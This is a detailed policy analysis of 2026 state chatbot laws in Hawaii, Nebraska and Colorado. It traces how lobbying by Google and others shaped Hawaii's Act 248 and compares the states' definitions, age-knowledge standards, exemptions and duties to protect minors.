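Several child-safety advocates preferred a rival chatbot bill, HB 1782, which by 24 March had passed the House and was before the Senate. It let families sue, and it required "reasonable and proportionate age assurance measures" where a chatbot posed a material risk of harm to minors. It also required measures to stop chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as sentient or as possible romantic partners, and from manipulating minors into emotional dependence.

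The first House hearing on SB 3001, on 18 March, drew a different set of companies and groups. In written testimony, the Hawaii Department of Education (2026) supported the bill, and NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, opposed it. NetChoice liked the disclosure rules and crisis protocols but said the data limits belonged in a general privacy law. It also warned that the advertising ban would hurt small companies more than large ones, and that the bill's definition could cover tutoring tools and customer-service bots. TechNet, which had also written to Nebraska's committee, made a similar complaint about the data limits.

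CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, wanted an exemption for customer-service chatbots and supplied the wording. The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, opposed SB 3001 unless legislators added provisions from HB 1782. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in AI, supported the bill but wanted a private right of action and no exemption for chatbots inside other products.

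Neither the written file nor the list of witnesses in the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1269-26* (2026) includes Google. Transformer reported that Google's representative suggested changes at this hearing. If so, the changes were probably suggested aloud, and the published papers do not record them.

The committee made changes that favored the trade associations. It removed the data limits, including the advertising ban, without giving a reason. It also added CTIA's customer-service exemption almost verbatim, as the text from the Hawaii State Legislature shows. The Arizona and Nebraska bills had the same exemption. In Hawaii, the record shows that the wireless industry asked for it.

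The next committee, on 24 March, moved the bill in the other direction. Mick Tobin, a co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, told it that Google was probably among the companies pushing across the country to exempt chatbots inside other products. He named Snapchat's My AI and Instagram's Meta AI as chatbots that could escape the law. He relied on Transformer's article as evidence of coordination, so his testimony is not independent confirmation. The Transparency Coalition overstated the exemption by saying that it would cover Gemini itself. It covered only features inside other programs, and Gemini also has its own app.

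Google's testimony for that hearing arrived late and is in the file headed by the Hawaii Department of Education (2026). Google asked only for a new version of the clause on parental tools, which would have operators offer tools for managing a minor's "screen time and account settings". The existing clause covered "privacy and account settings" and did not mention screen time.

The committee did not adopt Google's clause. The Hawaii State Legislature's text of HD 2 added HB 1782's protections for minors almost word for word and removed every product exemption from the definition. Tobin later wrote that his group had "secured" these changes. But HD 2 kept the reasonable-certainty standard, which his group wanted to loosen, and replaced the mild disclaimer about private suits with a ban on such suits. No written submission for the hearing had asked for that ban. William Caron, a member of the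 public who submitted testimony at several hearings, praised the other changes but called the ban "a serious mistake".

On 1 April the House Judiciary and Hawaiian Affairs Committee took up HD 2. The file of testimony opens with *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google, which again submitted its testimony late, repeated its request for the screen-time clause. It also asked the committee to restore the exemptions from HD 1 and delete paragraph (d)(2)(B), which contained nearly everything that had come from HB 1782.

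That last request conflicted with the rest of Google's testimony. Parsons still praised the bill for its measures against "romantic or sentient personas", but those measures were now in the paragraph she wanted to delete. She did not explain why she wanted it deleted. Google may have objected to the paragraph's broader language on manipulation, or it may have reused an earlier list of reasons for support. The same list had appeared in its testimony on SD 1 and HD 1, neither of which contained the persona measures.

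Other companies and trade groups wanted a narrower bill. CTIA and Charter Communications asked for exemptions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, opposed the bill and wanted its protections for minors to stop at age 13. The Entertainment Software Association wanted video game characters left out.

CTIA and CCIA proposed the same altered exemption for virtual assistants. HD 1 exempted only voice assistants on consumer devices, but the associations' version also covered assistants that people activate by text. CCIA presented its list as the definition in HD 1, though HD 1 did not contain those words. The two associations must have shared a draft or copied from a common source. Google asked in its own submission only for the exemptions "from the HD1" and did not include the altered wording.

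The committee rejected all of these requests. According to the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026), the committee's substantive changes were to delete a duplicated item, define four terms and make it easier to prove that an operator had presented a chatbot as a provider of mental health care. The attorney general's office and the Office of Consumer Protection had asked for all three changes. The Hawaii State Legislature's HD 3 therefore went to conference with strong limits on manipulation, no product exemptions and a reminder every three hours.

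### The conference committee and Act 248

The conference committee rewrote much of the bill. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists 17 groups of changes but gives only a general reason for the bill, that some people are at higher risk of being misled by AI that mimics empathy.

The committee made two changes that went against Google. It restored the hourly reminder for minors and made the law take effect as soon as the governor approved it. But an operator that displays a permanent notice still does not have to send any reminders.

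Another change replaced "conversational artificial intelligence service" with "AI companion", a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship with its user. This narrowed the law to chatbots that behave in certain ways, whether or not they are part of another product. In its testimony, CTIA had argued that the bill should focus on systems that simulate human emotion. The Young People's Alliance, on the other side, had testified that the bill should define companion systems as well as the broader category.

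The committee also deleted most of what HD 2 had taken from HB 1782. According to Hawaii State Legislature records, the signed Act omits the rules on romantic and sentient personas and the list of manipulative techniques. It replaces them with a shorter rule that operators must not let a companion discourage a minor from ending a conversation. The Act does not require age assurance. In its findings, the legislature says that regulation should avoid making companies collect data such as identity documents to verify age.

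Google's screen-time clause appeared at this stage. Google had proposed that operators "make available tools for minor account holders and their parents or guardians". The Act requires them to "make tools available for users and their parents and guardians". In both versions the tools are for managing "screen time and account settings". This match between Google's requests and the Act is the hardest to explain as a coincidence, because no earlier draft had mentioned screen time and nobody else had asked for the clause in the written testimony for the two hearings where Google proposed it.

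The definition of an operator also changed. Every earlier draft covered someone who "develops or makes available" a chatbot, but the Act says "develops and makes available". The conference report does not list this change, and Google had not asked for it in writing.

The table follows all 13 of Google's written requests. Google gave reasons only for the February ones.

| Google's request | Google's reason | What the drafts did | Act 248 |
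|---|---|---|---|
| **10 February:** remind minors every three hours instead of every hour | Consistency with California and New York | Three hours from SD 1 to HD 3 | Every hour, unless the operator displays a permanent notice |
| Delete the duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Duplicative and not technically feasible | Deleted in SD 1 | No such duty, but operators must report any protocols they have against responses promoting suicide or self-harm |
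| Delete the notices about suitability for minors and liability | Unclear | Deleted in SD 1 | Neither notice |
| Amend the clause on parental tools | Families need a range of privacy-preserving settings | SD 1 removed the line at age 16 | Replaced by the screen-time clause |
| Delete the sentence on unfair or deceptive practices | It amounts to a private right of action | Kept throughout; HD 2 added a ban on private suits | Kept, with a statement that it creates no private right of action |
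| Remove guest users | Operators can meet the requirements only for people who have logged in | Removed in SD 1 | Covers only people with an account or profile |
| Remove chatbots integrated into other products | The bill would reach Google Maps and Gemini in Google Docs | Wording removed in SD 1; HD 2 also removed the exemption for such chatbots | New "AI companion" definition, with no exemption for chatbots inside other products |
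| Allow a year before the law takes effect | Time to prepare | 1 July 2027 from SD 1 to HD 3 | In force on approval, 14 July 2026; annual reports begin in 2028 |
| **4 March:** widen the liability shield for model developers | None | Not adopted | Still limited to systems that a third party develops |
| Define targeted advertising narrowly | None | Not adopted; HD 1 removed the advertising ban | No rule on advertising |
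| **24 March and 1 April:** replace the parental-tools clause with one on screen time | None | Not adopted in HD 2 or HD 3 | Adopted almost word for word |
| **1 April:** delete paragraph (d)(2)(B) | None | Kept in HD 3, apart from one duplicated item | Mostly deleted; the rule against urging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct remains |
| Restore HD 1's product exemptions | None | Not adopted in HD 3 | Not restored, but the new definition is narrower |

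### Reading the matches

A match between a request and the final text does not prove that the request caused the change. Google wanted a narrower advertising rule, and the Act has none. But the House committee removed the rule after NetChoice and TechNet had objected to it. Google also wanted paragraph (d)(2)(B) deleted. NetChoice had earlier asked for the removal of what it called "behavioral design prohibitions", and the attorney general's office had raised constitutional concerns about similar language in February. Any of these could have influenced the conference committee, as could private conversations with no public record.

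Hawaii's committees adopted wording from others besides Google. They copied sentences from the attorney general's office, the Office of Consumer Protection and CTIA, and they took a whole set of protections from HB 1782 at the urging of a youth group.

The timing is still some evidence of Google's influence. Google was most successful in SD 1, when it was the only witness asking in writing for the changes it got. Once other industry groups and the advocates joined in, the House committees granted none of Google's written requests, and the conference committee reversed two of its gains from February. The main exception is the screen-time clause, which Google proposed twice. Two House committees did not adopt it, but it then appeared in the final text without a published explanation.

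## Which chatbots and which users the laws cover

A chatbot law protects a child only if the product the child is using fits the law's definition and the operator knows enough about the child's age. If the operator of a covered product takes the child for an adult, the child gets only the protections an adult would get.

Some duties don't depend on the user's age. Nebraska and Colorado require operators to have a crisis protocol for any user who mentions suicide or self-harm. If Colorado's law had been in force in 2023, Character.AI would have needed one for Juliana Peralta whatever birth date she had given.

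### How the states define the product

Nebraska's law covers software that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation". The definition doesn't mention companionship or emotion, so it can cover general assistants as well as companion chatbots. The law excludes seven kinds of product, including developer tools and customer-service chatbots.

Colorado uses almost the same core definition but adds that the communications must be "adaptive", according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). That word probably excludes simple programs that only give prewritten answers. Hawaii instead covers only an "AI companion", which it defines by three behaviours.

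| | Nebraska (LB 525) | Colorado (HB 1263) | Hawaii (Act 248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Public software that primarily simulates human conversation | The same, through "adaptive" communications | A system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship in three specified ways |
| Chatbot inside another product | Exempt if the other product is not itself a conversational AI service | A Senate committee added a narrower exemption, which may have survived | No exemption |
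| Who can receive the child protections | Account holders | Account holders and other users | People with an account or profile |
| What the operator must know | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that the user is under 18 | That the user is a minor, after using reasonable methods to estimate age | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that the user is under 18 |
| Start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 14 July 2026 |

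Oregon and Washington also have chatbot laws. Tobey and colleagues counted these, along with Nebraska's and Colorado's, as laws on companion chatbots, so the label is a poor guide to how widely a law applies. The exemptions matter more, and Transformer noted that Oregon's bill lacked the exemption for chatbots inside other services.

Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT "primarily simulates human conversation" is debatable. People use it to write essays and code, and the conversation is mostly a means to that end. In comments on Colorado's planned rules, NetChoice asked the state to clarify that the phrase excludes general-purpose productivity tools, arguing that the law's core concern was companion-style services marketed to consumers.

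The wording of both laws fits the broader reading better. Each legislature wrote a separate exclusion for tools marketed to businesses, which would hardly be necessary if the definition already left out productivity tools. In its letter supporting Nebraska's bill, Google also said the bill would hold every operator to a standard on crisis referrals that Google already met, which suggests it expected the law to apply to Gemini.

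Two of Nebraska's other exclusions could exempt chatbots that children confide in. One excludes products designed to deal with "a narrow and discrete topic", which might include a chatbot built only to discuss dating or loneliness. The other excludes voice-activated assistants on consumer devices, regardless of what they can talk about.

By 20 April, the state House had amended the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) to put conditions on both exclusions. These products were exempt only if they could not produce sexually explicit material or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm, so an assistant that can talk about any subject would not qualify.

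### Hawaii's three-part test

Under Hawaii's Act, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship with the user by doing all of the following:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user
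- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The Hawaii State Legislature joined these items with "and", so the law doesn't cover a chatbot that lacks any one of them. General assistants can remember details between sessions and discuss a user's private life, so any dispute over whether the law covers them is likely to be about the emotional questions.

The Act doesn't define "unprompted". Suppose a girl writes that she had a bad day at school and the chatbot asks whether she felt lonely. The question goes further than a direct response needs to, but the operator could argue that her message prompted it. That argument would be much weaker if she had asked for help with fractions and the chatbot had asked whether she was still sad about her friend.

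An operator could also escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking such questions. The chatbot could still remember a child's secrets and discuss them with her every night, but the operator would no longer owe her a crisis protocol or protection from sexual content under the Act. The legislature was worried about simulated attachment, so it may welcome an incentive to drop the questions, but exemption from every other duty is a very large reward.

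The Act's purpose clause refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems, which sounds broader than the definition. A court can use a purpose clause to interpret unclear words such as "unprompted", but it would struggle to read the definition's "and" as "or".

### Chatbots inside other products

Nebraska's most disputed exclusion is for "a feature within another software application", website or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". The last phrase could describe either the feature or the program around it. If it described the feature, the clause would only exempt things that the law didn't cover anyway. Courts generally avoid readings that make a clause redundant, so the phrase probably describes the surrounding program. That reading exempts Gemini in Google Docs, because a word processor is not a conversational AI service.

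When Google asked Hawaii to narrow its definition, it cited Google Maps and Gemini in Docs as products the bill shouldn't cover. This is reasonable, because a child is unlikely to become emotionally dependent on a map, and regular reminders that its suggestions come from AI would do little for her safety.

The clause exempts far more than maps and document summaries, because it depends on where a company puts a chatbot, regardless of what the chatbot can say. Mick Tobin warned that Meta AI in Instagram could be exempt, and Nebraska's wording seems to support him. Instagram is mainly for sharing pictures and messages with other people, so a chatbot inside it is a feature of a program that is not a conversational AI service. The same chatbot would be covered if Meta offered it as a separate app.

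Nebraska's attorney general could reply that Meta AI is a separate service and that Instagram only provides a way to reach it. The law doesn't define "feature", so this argument is possible. But a chat window inside Instagram fits the ordinary meaning of the word well, so the state would have the harder case to make.

The exclusion would apply only to the versions of Gemini inside Google's other products, although some critics feared it would exempt Gemini as a whole. How much this matters depends on what those versions can do. A panel that can only summarise the open document poses little risk. But if the panel will discuss anything, a child can have much the same conversation there as in the Gemini app, without the legal protections.

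A legislature could exempt maps without exempting Instagram's chatbot by limiting what an exempt feature can talk about. The Colorado House's text did this for video games, exempting a game's chatbot only if it kept to the subject of the game.

### Colorado's amendment L.019

As introduced in February, Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263* had the same exclusion as Nebraska's bill, exempting a feature within another program that was not a conversational AI service. By 20 April the House had removed that clause but added other exclusions, including ones for theme-park attractions and shopping assistants.

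On 5 May the Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee restored a narrower version of the exclusion by adopting amendment L.019 without objection. The amendment's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, names only a member of the legislature's drafting staff, so it doesn't show who wanted the change.

L.019 exempts a feature within another program unless the feature is designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, is a conversational AI service, or is "a feature of a social media platform". The social media limit means that Meta AI in Instagram, the critics' main example, is not exempt.

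It is less clear whether L.019 exempts Gemini in Docs, because the exemption has the same grammatical problem as Nebraska's clause, in a worse form. If "conversational artificial intelligence service" refers to the surrounding program, Gemini in Docs is exempt, provided it is not designed as a companion. But the limit on social media plainly describes the feature. If the other limits do too, no feature that meets the law's general definition can qualify for the exemption, and the exemption has no effect. A court would probably try to give the clause some effect, but it would have to read the sentence as switching from the feature to the program partway through.

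The same amendment loosened two other exclusions. An educational tool no longer had to be "narrowly tailored" to be exempt. For virtual assistants, L.019 replaced "maintain" with "encourage" in the condition about suicide and self-harm, so an assistant that could discuss suicide might be exempt as long as it could not encourage the discussion.

At least part of L.019 became law. The official summary of the enacted law contains L.019's new definition of an operator, which is anyone who develops a conversational AI service and makes it publicly available, or who offers one to a consumer. Since that definition survived, the exemption for embedded features probably did too, but the summary doesn't list the law's exemptions. The full Senate adopted four more amendments on 8 May, any of which could have altered the exemption, and the House accepted the Senate's version four days later.

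Colorado's attorney general may settle some of these questions. The law does not require him to make rules about chatbots, but he decided rules would help companies understand their duties, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office filed a draft on 11 August and invited comments until 26 October.

In that draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed treating a system as accessible to the general public when a company makes it available to consumers "directly through a product or service". Under this definition, a chatbot would not need its own app to count as public. That would help the state in a dispute over an embedded chatbot, but a rule can't override an exemption in the statute.

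### What the operator must know about a user's age

Once a law covers the product, the child protections depend on the law's knowledge standard, the rule for how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor. These standards differ. Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot app that she is 20, then mentions her eighth-grade teacher a week later.

An operator has *actual knowledge* if it in fact knows the girl's age. It would have known if she had given her true birth date at sign-up, but she gave a false one. Its computers processed her remark about the teacher, but perhaps no employee read it. The Nebraska and Hawaii laws don't specify whether the company would then know what she had written, so a court would have to decide.

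Both of those laws accept *reasonable certainty* as an alternative to actual knowledge, and neither defines it. The phrase must cover something beyond actual knowledge, or the legislatures would not have needed it. It might apply if the company's own software had classified the girl as almost certainly under 18. But certainty is a high standard, and one mention of an eighth-grade teacher might not meet it, because it could come from a parent or from an adult writing a story.

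Nebraska's law defines a minor as someone who the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, is under 18, "based upon the circumstance". A 13-year-old whom the operator takes for an adult is therefore not a minor under that law. Hawaii defines a minor as anyone under 18 but puts the knowledge requirement in the operator's duties, with the same result.

In Hawaii, the trade association Chamber of Progress feared that "reasonable certainty" would push companies to check ages, while child-safety advocates called this kind of wording a loophole. The text supports the advocates, because neither state requires an operator to look for evidence of a user's age, and an operator that looks may find evidence that gives it more duties. A cautious company might still check, because it can't be sure how a court would interpret an undefined phrase.

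The advocates' model bill uses a broader standard, under which the operator must protect a user if it knows *or should know* from the circumstances that the user is a minor. A company therefore couldn't defend itself by ignoring evidence that a reasonable company would have noticed. The girl's remark might be enough evidence, particularly if she had also written about homework and her classmates. But a company would have to search private conversations for signs of age, or treat many adults as children to be safe. It also couldn't know in advance how many signs a court would require.

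Colorado kept a knowledge requirement but also required operators to estimate users' ages using "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods." According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026), an age range is enough. The House text also let operators "obtain" a user's age, but the summary of the final law mentions only estimating it.

The duty to estimate users' ages removes much of the benefit of not asking. An operator that made no attempt to estimate ages would break the law even if it never learned that a particular user was 13. If it used a reasonable method that mistook that user for an adult, it would probably have met the duty, but the user would still not get the protections for minors.

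### Guests and false birth dates

Nebraska's protections apply only to a *minor account holder*, meaning a child who has an account or profile. A 13-year-old who uses a chatbot without signing in doesn't qualify, even if she types her age in the first message. Colorado's law avoids this gap by covering "other users" as well as account holders.

The gap is widest in Hawaii, where the Act defines a "user" as someone with an account or profile and uses that word throughout. Its crisis protocol is for "user prompts" about suicide or self-harm, so read literally, it doesn't have to cover a guest who writes about killing herself. Nebraska's crisis protocol also refers to users, but Nebraska's law doesn't define the word, so it should have its ordinary meaning and include guests.

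Google's reason for leaving guests out was that operators could meet the requirements only for logged-in users. This is a good argument about parental controls, which work through an account, but a much weaker one about other protections. An operator can show a guest a notice, block sexual images or give a crisis line without knowing who the guest is. It could also give every guest the settings it uses for minors and ask adults who want different settings to log in. Some adults would object, but nobody would have to show an identity document to start a conversation.

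False birth dates are a harder problem because an operator can't identify children without checking adults too, including those who want to ask privately about their health or debts. Checking identity documents would catch more children but create a store of sensitive records that somebody might steal or misuse. Estimating age from conversations avoids the documents, but it involves analysing what people write. Hawaii's legislature favoured privacy in the findings of its Act.

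A second Colorado law, Senate Bill 26-051, may make age checks less intrusive. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* says the law requires the provider of a device's operating system to collect the user's age or birth date during account setup. The provider turns this into an age range that it can share with apps. App developers must request the age range when someone downloads and opens the app, and must use it to comply with other laws unless they have reliable evidence that the user's age is different. California also has an age-signal rule.

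Under this system a chatbot company can learn that a user is a minor without seeing a birth certificate. It should work best when a parent sets up a child's phone and enters the right age. It won't help much if the child sets up the phone and lies, or borrows a parent's tablet. Google would both supply the age information, through its Android operating system, and receive it, through Gemini.

Excluding guests is harder to defend than the reluctance to demand documents, because several of the protections would be easy to extend to everyone. Colorado's duty to estimate users' ages seems a sensible compromise for dealing with children who lie about theirs. How well it works will depend on which methods the state accepts as reasonable and how often those methods misclassify children as adults.

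### Five chatbots and two 13-year-olds

The first table applies the laws to particular products for a 13-year-old who creates an account and gives her real age. "Clear" means the law's protections for minors apply to her, and "excluded" means they don't. The table assumes the company lets her use the chatbot, whatever its own age rules are. The Colorado column is based on the House text as amended by L.019 and the official summary of the enacted law, so one of the later Senate amendments could change a result.

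| **She gives her real age** | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Arguable: "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" |
| ChatGPT | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Arguable: "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" |
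| Gemini app | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Clear: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Arguable: "designed to simulate" a relationship |
| Gemini in Docs | Excluded: "a feature within another software application" | Arguable: "not a conversational artificial intelligence service" | Excluded: no "sustained human or human-like relationship" |
| Meta AI in Instagram | Excluded: "a feature within another software application" | Clear: "a feature of a social media platform" cannot use the exemption | Arguable: "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" |

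Character.AI has the strongest case for coverage in Hawaii, but even there the result isn't certain. Users create nearly all of its characters, so the company could argue that it didn't design them to ask emotional questions. The state could answer that the company built a system for sustained relationships with characters and knew how they behaved.

In Hawaii, Google could rely on its own safeguards for the Gemini app. It testified that it had designed Gemini to help prevent simulated human relationships with users under 18. If the safeguards work, the version this girl uses may not be an AI companion. She would then have Google's voluntary protections but no legal right to them under the Act, and Google could change them without violating the Act. In Nebraska, Google might also invoke the exclusion for voice-activated assistants where Gemini serves as a phone's voice assistant, but that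 argument would be weak for an app in which people type their messages.

In Hawaii, Meta could also argue that the Act doesn't cover the girl, because it applies to people who have an account or profile "to use an AI companion" and she opened hers to use Instagram. The state could reply that the same account also gives her access to Meta AI.

The second table is for a 13-year-old who says she is an adult and gives the company no other clear sign of her age.

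| **She claims to be an adult** | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, ChatGPT and the Gemini app | Excluded: no "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" | Arguable: "commercially reasonable methods" to estimate age | Excluded: no "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" |
| Gemini in Docs | Excluded: "a feature within another software application" | Arguable: the embedded-feature exemption, then "commercially reasonable methods" | Excluded: no "sustained human or human-like relationship" |
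| Meta AI in Instagram | Excluded: "a feature within another software application" | Arguable: "commercially reasonable methods" to estimate age | Excluded: no "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" |

In Nebraska the crisis protocol would still cover her on Character.AI, ChatGPT and the Gemini app, because it applies to users of any age. In Hawaii it would cover her only if the chatbot counted as an AI companion.

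If she later wrote that she was in eighth grade, her exclusion on those three apps would become arguable in both states. The operator would then have some evidence of her age, but whether it amounted to "reasonable certainty" would be in dispute. For Meta AI in Instagram, the remark could matter in Hawaii but not in Nebraska, where the product is exempt regardless of what Meta knows about her.

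## What the laws require chatbots to do, and Colorado's dispute over it

When a law covers a chatbot and the operator knows that a user is a child, the operator has several duties to that child. These duties are similar from state to state. They cover sexual content, simulated romance and emotional dependence, reward schemes, tools for parents, annual reports, telling users that the chatbot isn't human, and responding to talk of suicide. The laws differ more in how much effort they require of operators, which often depends on a single word such as "reasonable".

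Legislators rewrote most of the duties in Colorado's HB 1263 between February and May 2026, and Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, asked the governor to veto the revised bill.

The table compares the duties in the bill as the Colorado General Assembly published it on introduction in February, in the text with the House's amendments of 20 April, and in the enacted law. The last column relies on the legislature's official summary and on the final fiscal note by its nonpartisan staff, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

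| Duty | Introduced bill | House text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell minors the chatbot is AI | A permanent notice, or regular notices, or a truthful answer when asked | A truthful answer when asked, plus a permanent notice or regular ones | Permanent, repeated or responsive disclosure |
| Tell everyone | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Always |
| Respond to suicidal messages | "Reasonable efforts" to refer the user to a crisis service | A referral, and escalation in repeated or severe cases | A protocol that refers the user to a crisis service |
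| Keep sexual content from minors | "Reasonable measures" | "Technically feasible measures" | "Technically feasible measures", plus a protocol for ending some conversations |
| Prevent simulated emotional dependence | "Reasonable measures" | "Reasonable measures", extended to isolation from other people | "Technically feasible measures", according to the summary |
| Rewards for minors | No points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | The same | No points or rewards to encourage engagement |
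| Tools for parents | For children under 13; for teenagers "as appropriate, based on relevant risks" | For all minors | For minors or their parents |
| Claims of professional status | No wording that "indicates or implies" it | No wording that knowingly or recklessly "states" it | No wording that states it |
| Annual report | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | The same, plus measures of how well they work | Information on the crisis protocol |

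### Telling users that the chatbot is AI

The introduced bill gave operators three ways to tell a minor that the chatbot was AI, one of which was to answer truthfully if the minor asked. A separate rule for users of all ages required regular notices only where a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. An amendment in the South Dakota Legislature has a similar condition.

Under that condition, the operator of an app full of cartoon characters could have argued in its defence that no reasonable person would mistake them for people. If that argument had succeeded, a child who never asked would not have seen a notice. The House removed the condition, which also made violations easier to prove, because an investigator can check whether a notice is on the screen without showing what anybody believed.

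Colorado chose to require the notice every three hours, but the House let operators display a permanent notice instead, as Hawaii did. Because an operator can put a small label above the conversation and never interrupt it, the required frequency matters less than the argument over it in several states might suggest. Products without a screen need an occasional spoken notice.

### Crisis protocols and the reports on them

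Colorado's bill at first required operators only to make "reasonable efforts" to refer a suicidal user to a hotline, text line or similar service. The House made the referral a required part of the protocol. It also adopted a floor amendment by Representative Sean Camacho that added "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators" (Colorado General Assembly, *HB1263_L.008*, 2026).

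A rule on repeated warnings could matter a great deal in a case like Juliana's, in which a child mentioned suicide 55 times. But the House text did not define escalation. An operator might end the conversation, pass it to a trained person or just show the hotline number in larger type. The text did not require operators to tell a parent, and they could not count a referral to the police as a referral to a crisis service. The Senate may have removed escalation from the bill, since neither the official summary nor the fiscal note mentions it, but both documents are brief and may simply have left it out.

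The operator's duty is to have a protocol and carry it out, not to recognise every suicidal message. If a boy wrote that everyone would be better off without him and the software treated this as ordinary sadness, the operator could say that its protocol was in place and missed one message. To prove a violation, the state would probably need to show that the protocol often missed such messages, or that the operator knew about the weakness and didn't fix it.

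The annual reports could supply some of that evidence. From 1 July 2027, operators must report to the attorney general's office, which has to publish the data. The introduced bill asked for the number of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols. The number of referrals is weak evidence by itself, because a high count could mean that an operator is careful or only that its chatbot is popular, and it leaves out every message the software missed. The House text in the Colorado General Assembly's records let the attorney general demand further figures on "the efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards. He could use that power to request the proportion of suicidal messages that a chatbot fails to recognise.

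### Sexual content, romance and dependence

HB 1263 required operators to take measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit depictions for minors in words, pictures or sound, telling minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct, or taking part in erotic exchanges with them.

The House text used federal law's definition of sexually explicit conduct. In a second set of changes, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.020* (2026), the Senate committee then excluded evidence-based medical information and factual descriptions of reproductive health care. The exclusion would let a chatbot answer a teenager's question about contraception.

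The official summary of the enacted law uses the phrase "explicit sexual conduct" instead. An earlier state law (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) defines that phrase to include intercourse, erotic nudity and sexual excitement. Senators may have borrowed the definition from that law.

The rules on emotional dependence are harder to interpret. The introduced bill covered any statement that "simulates emotional dependence" and gave three examples: a claim to be human or sentient, a romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor. Read literally, the phrase describes a chatbot that pretends to need the child, perhaps by saying it will be lonely when she logs off. It is a poor description of a child's dependence on the chatbot, which can develop without any such statement if the chatbot is kind and always available.

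The House partly fixed this by adding responses that simulate "isolation from real-world supports", which is close to one of the Peralta family's allegations. The Senate committee then replaced "a sexual innuendo" with "companionship". This change could extend the rule to chatbots that act as devoted friends without flirting, as many companion characters do, but it also removed the only wording that expressly covered sexual suggestion short of explicit content.

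Hawaii's law has nothing this broad, because its legislature dropped similar provisions.

### Rewards, parents and professional titles

The Colorado House's version of the bill forbade "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the operator intended them to increase a minor's engagement. Slot machines use the same technique, because people keep playing when the next win might come at any moment.

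Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, described this rule more broadly in its press release *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), which lists points, streaks and badges as forbidden. But the House text would have allowed a badge for seven days of use in a row, because it arrives on a predictable day. The official summary of the enacted law does not mention intervals, but this does little to support the broader reading, because the summary of the introduced bill also left them out even though that bill's text plainly mentioned them. The state would also have to prove what the operator intended, probably from the operator's internal documents.

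The introduced bill required operators to give parents tools for managing the settings of children under 13, but for teenagers it required these tools only "as appropriate, based on relevant risks". That would have left much of the judgment to the operator. The House deleted the qualification, and a Senate committee amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.019* (2026), merged the two rules into one for all minors.

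The tools cover privacy and account settings. The House text required operators to let minors themselves control whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and whether the company used their data for training. Parents can use such tools only if they know their child has an account. Juliana's parents did not know she had the app, and the House text did not require operators to tell parents about a child's account.

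The House weakened the bill's rule on professional titles in one respect. The introduced version barred an operator from implying that a chatbot's output was equivalent to the services of a licensed professional, while the later text barred only knowingly or recklessly stating this. An operator could still break the rule if its chatbot called itself a licensed therapist, but probably not if the chatbot merely behaved like a therapist. The House also removed accountants and financial planners from the list of professions and added mental health professionals and dietitians.

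### "Reasonable" and "technically feasible"

The phrase Montoya objected to, "technically feasible", was added to the bill in response to critics who thought its standards were too loose. During the House debate, the Republican representative Brandi Bradley said that "undefined standards become uneven protection", because one company might do a lot and another "the bare minimum". According to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*, Representative Javier Mabrey, one of the sponsors, replied that an amendment would replace "reasonable measures" with "technically feasible". The amendment passed but changed only the rules on sexual content, so the House text kept "reasonable measures" for emotional dependence.

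Suppose a chatbot sends a sexually explicit message to a 14-year-old whose age the operator knows. What the state must prove depends on the standard:

- Under a flat ban, the state would need to prove only that the chatbot sent the message.
- Under "reasonable measures", it would need to prove that the operator took less care than a reasonable company would. The operator could point to the cost of a better filter, to what its competitors do, or to how rarely its chatbot sends such messages.
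- Under "technically feasible measures", the argument would be about whether the operator failed to use a safeguard that existing technology made possible.

Healthier Colorado says the "technically feasible" test depends only on what a system can do, "without factoring in economic or operational considerations", and that companies get no deference in deciding what is feasible. If courts agree, the test would be stricter than "reasonable", because an operator could not excuse itself by saying that a filter was expensive or annoyed its customers.

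Montoya read the phrase the opposite way, arguing that it would give technology companies too much power to decide whether they had to adopt a protection. If a company could not stop its products from exploiting children, she said, it should "keep them off the shelves".

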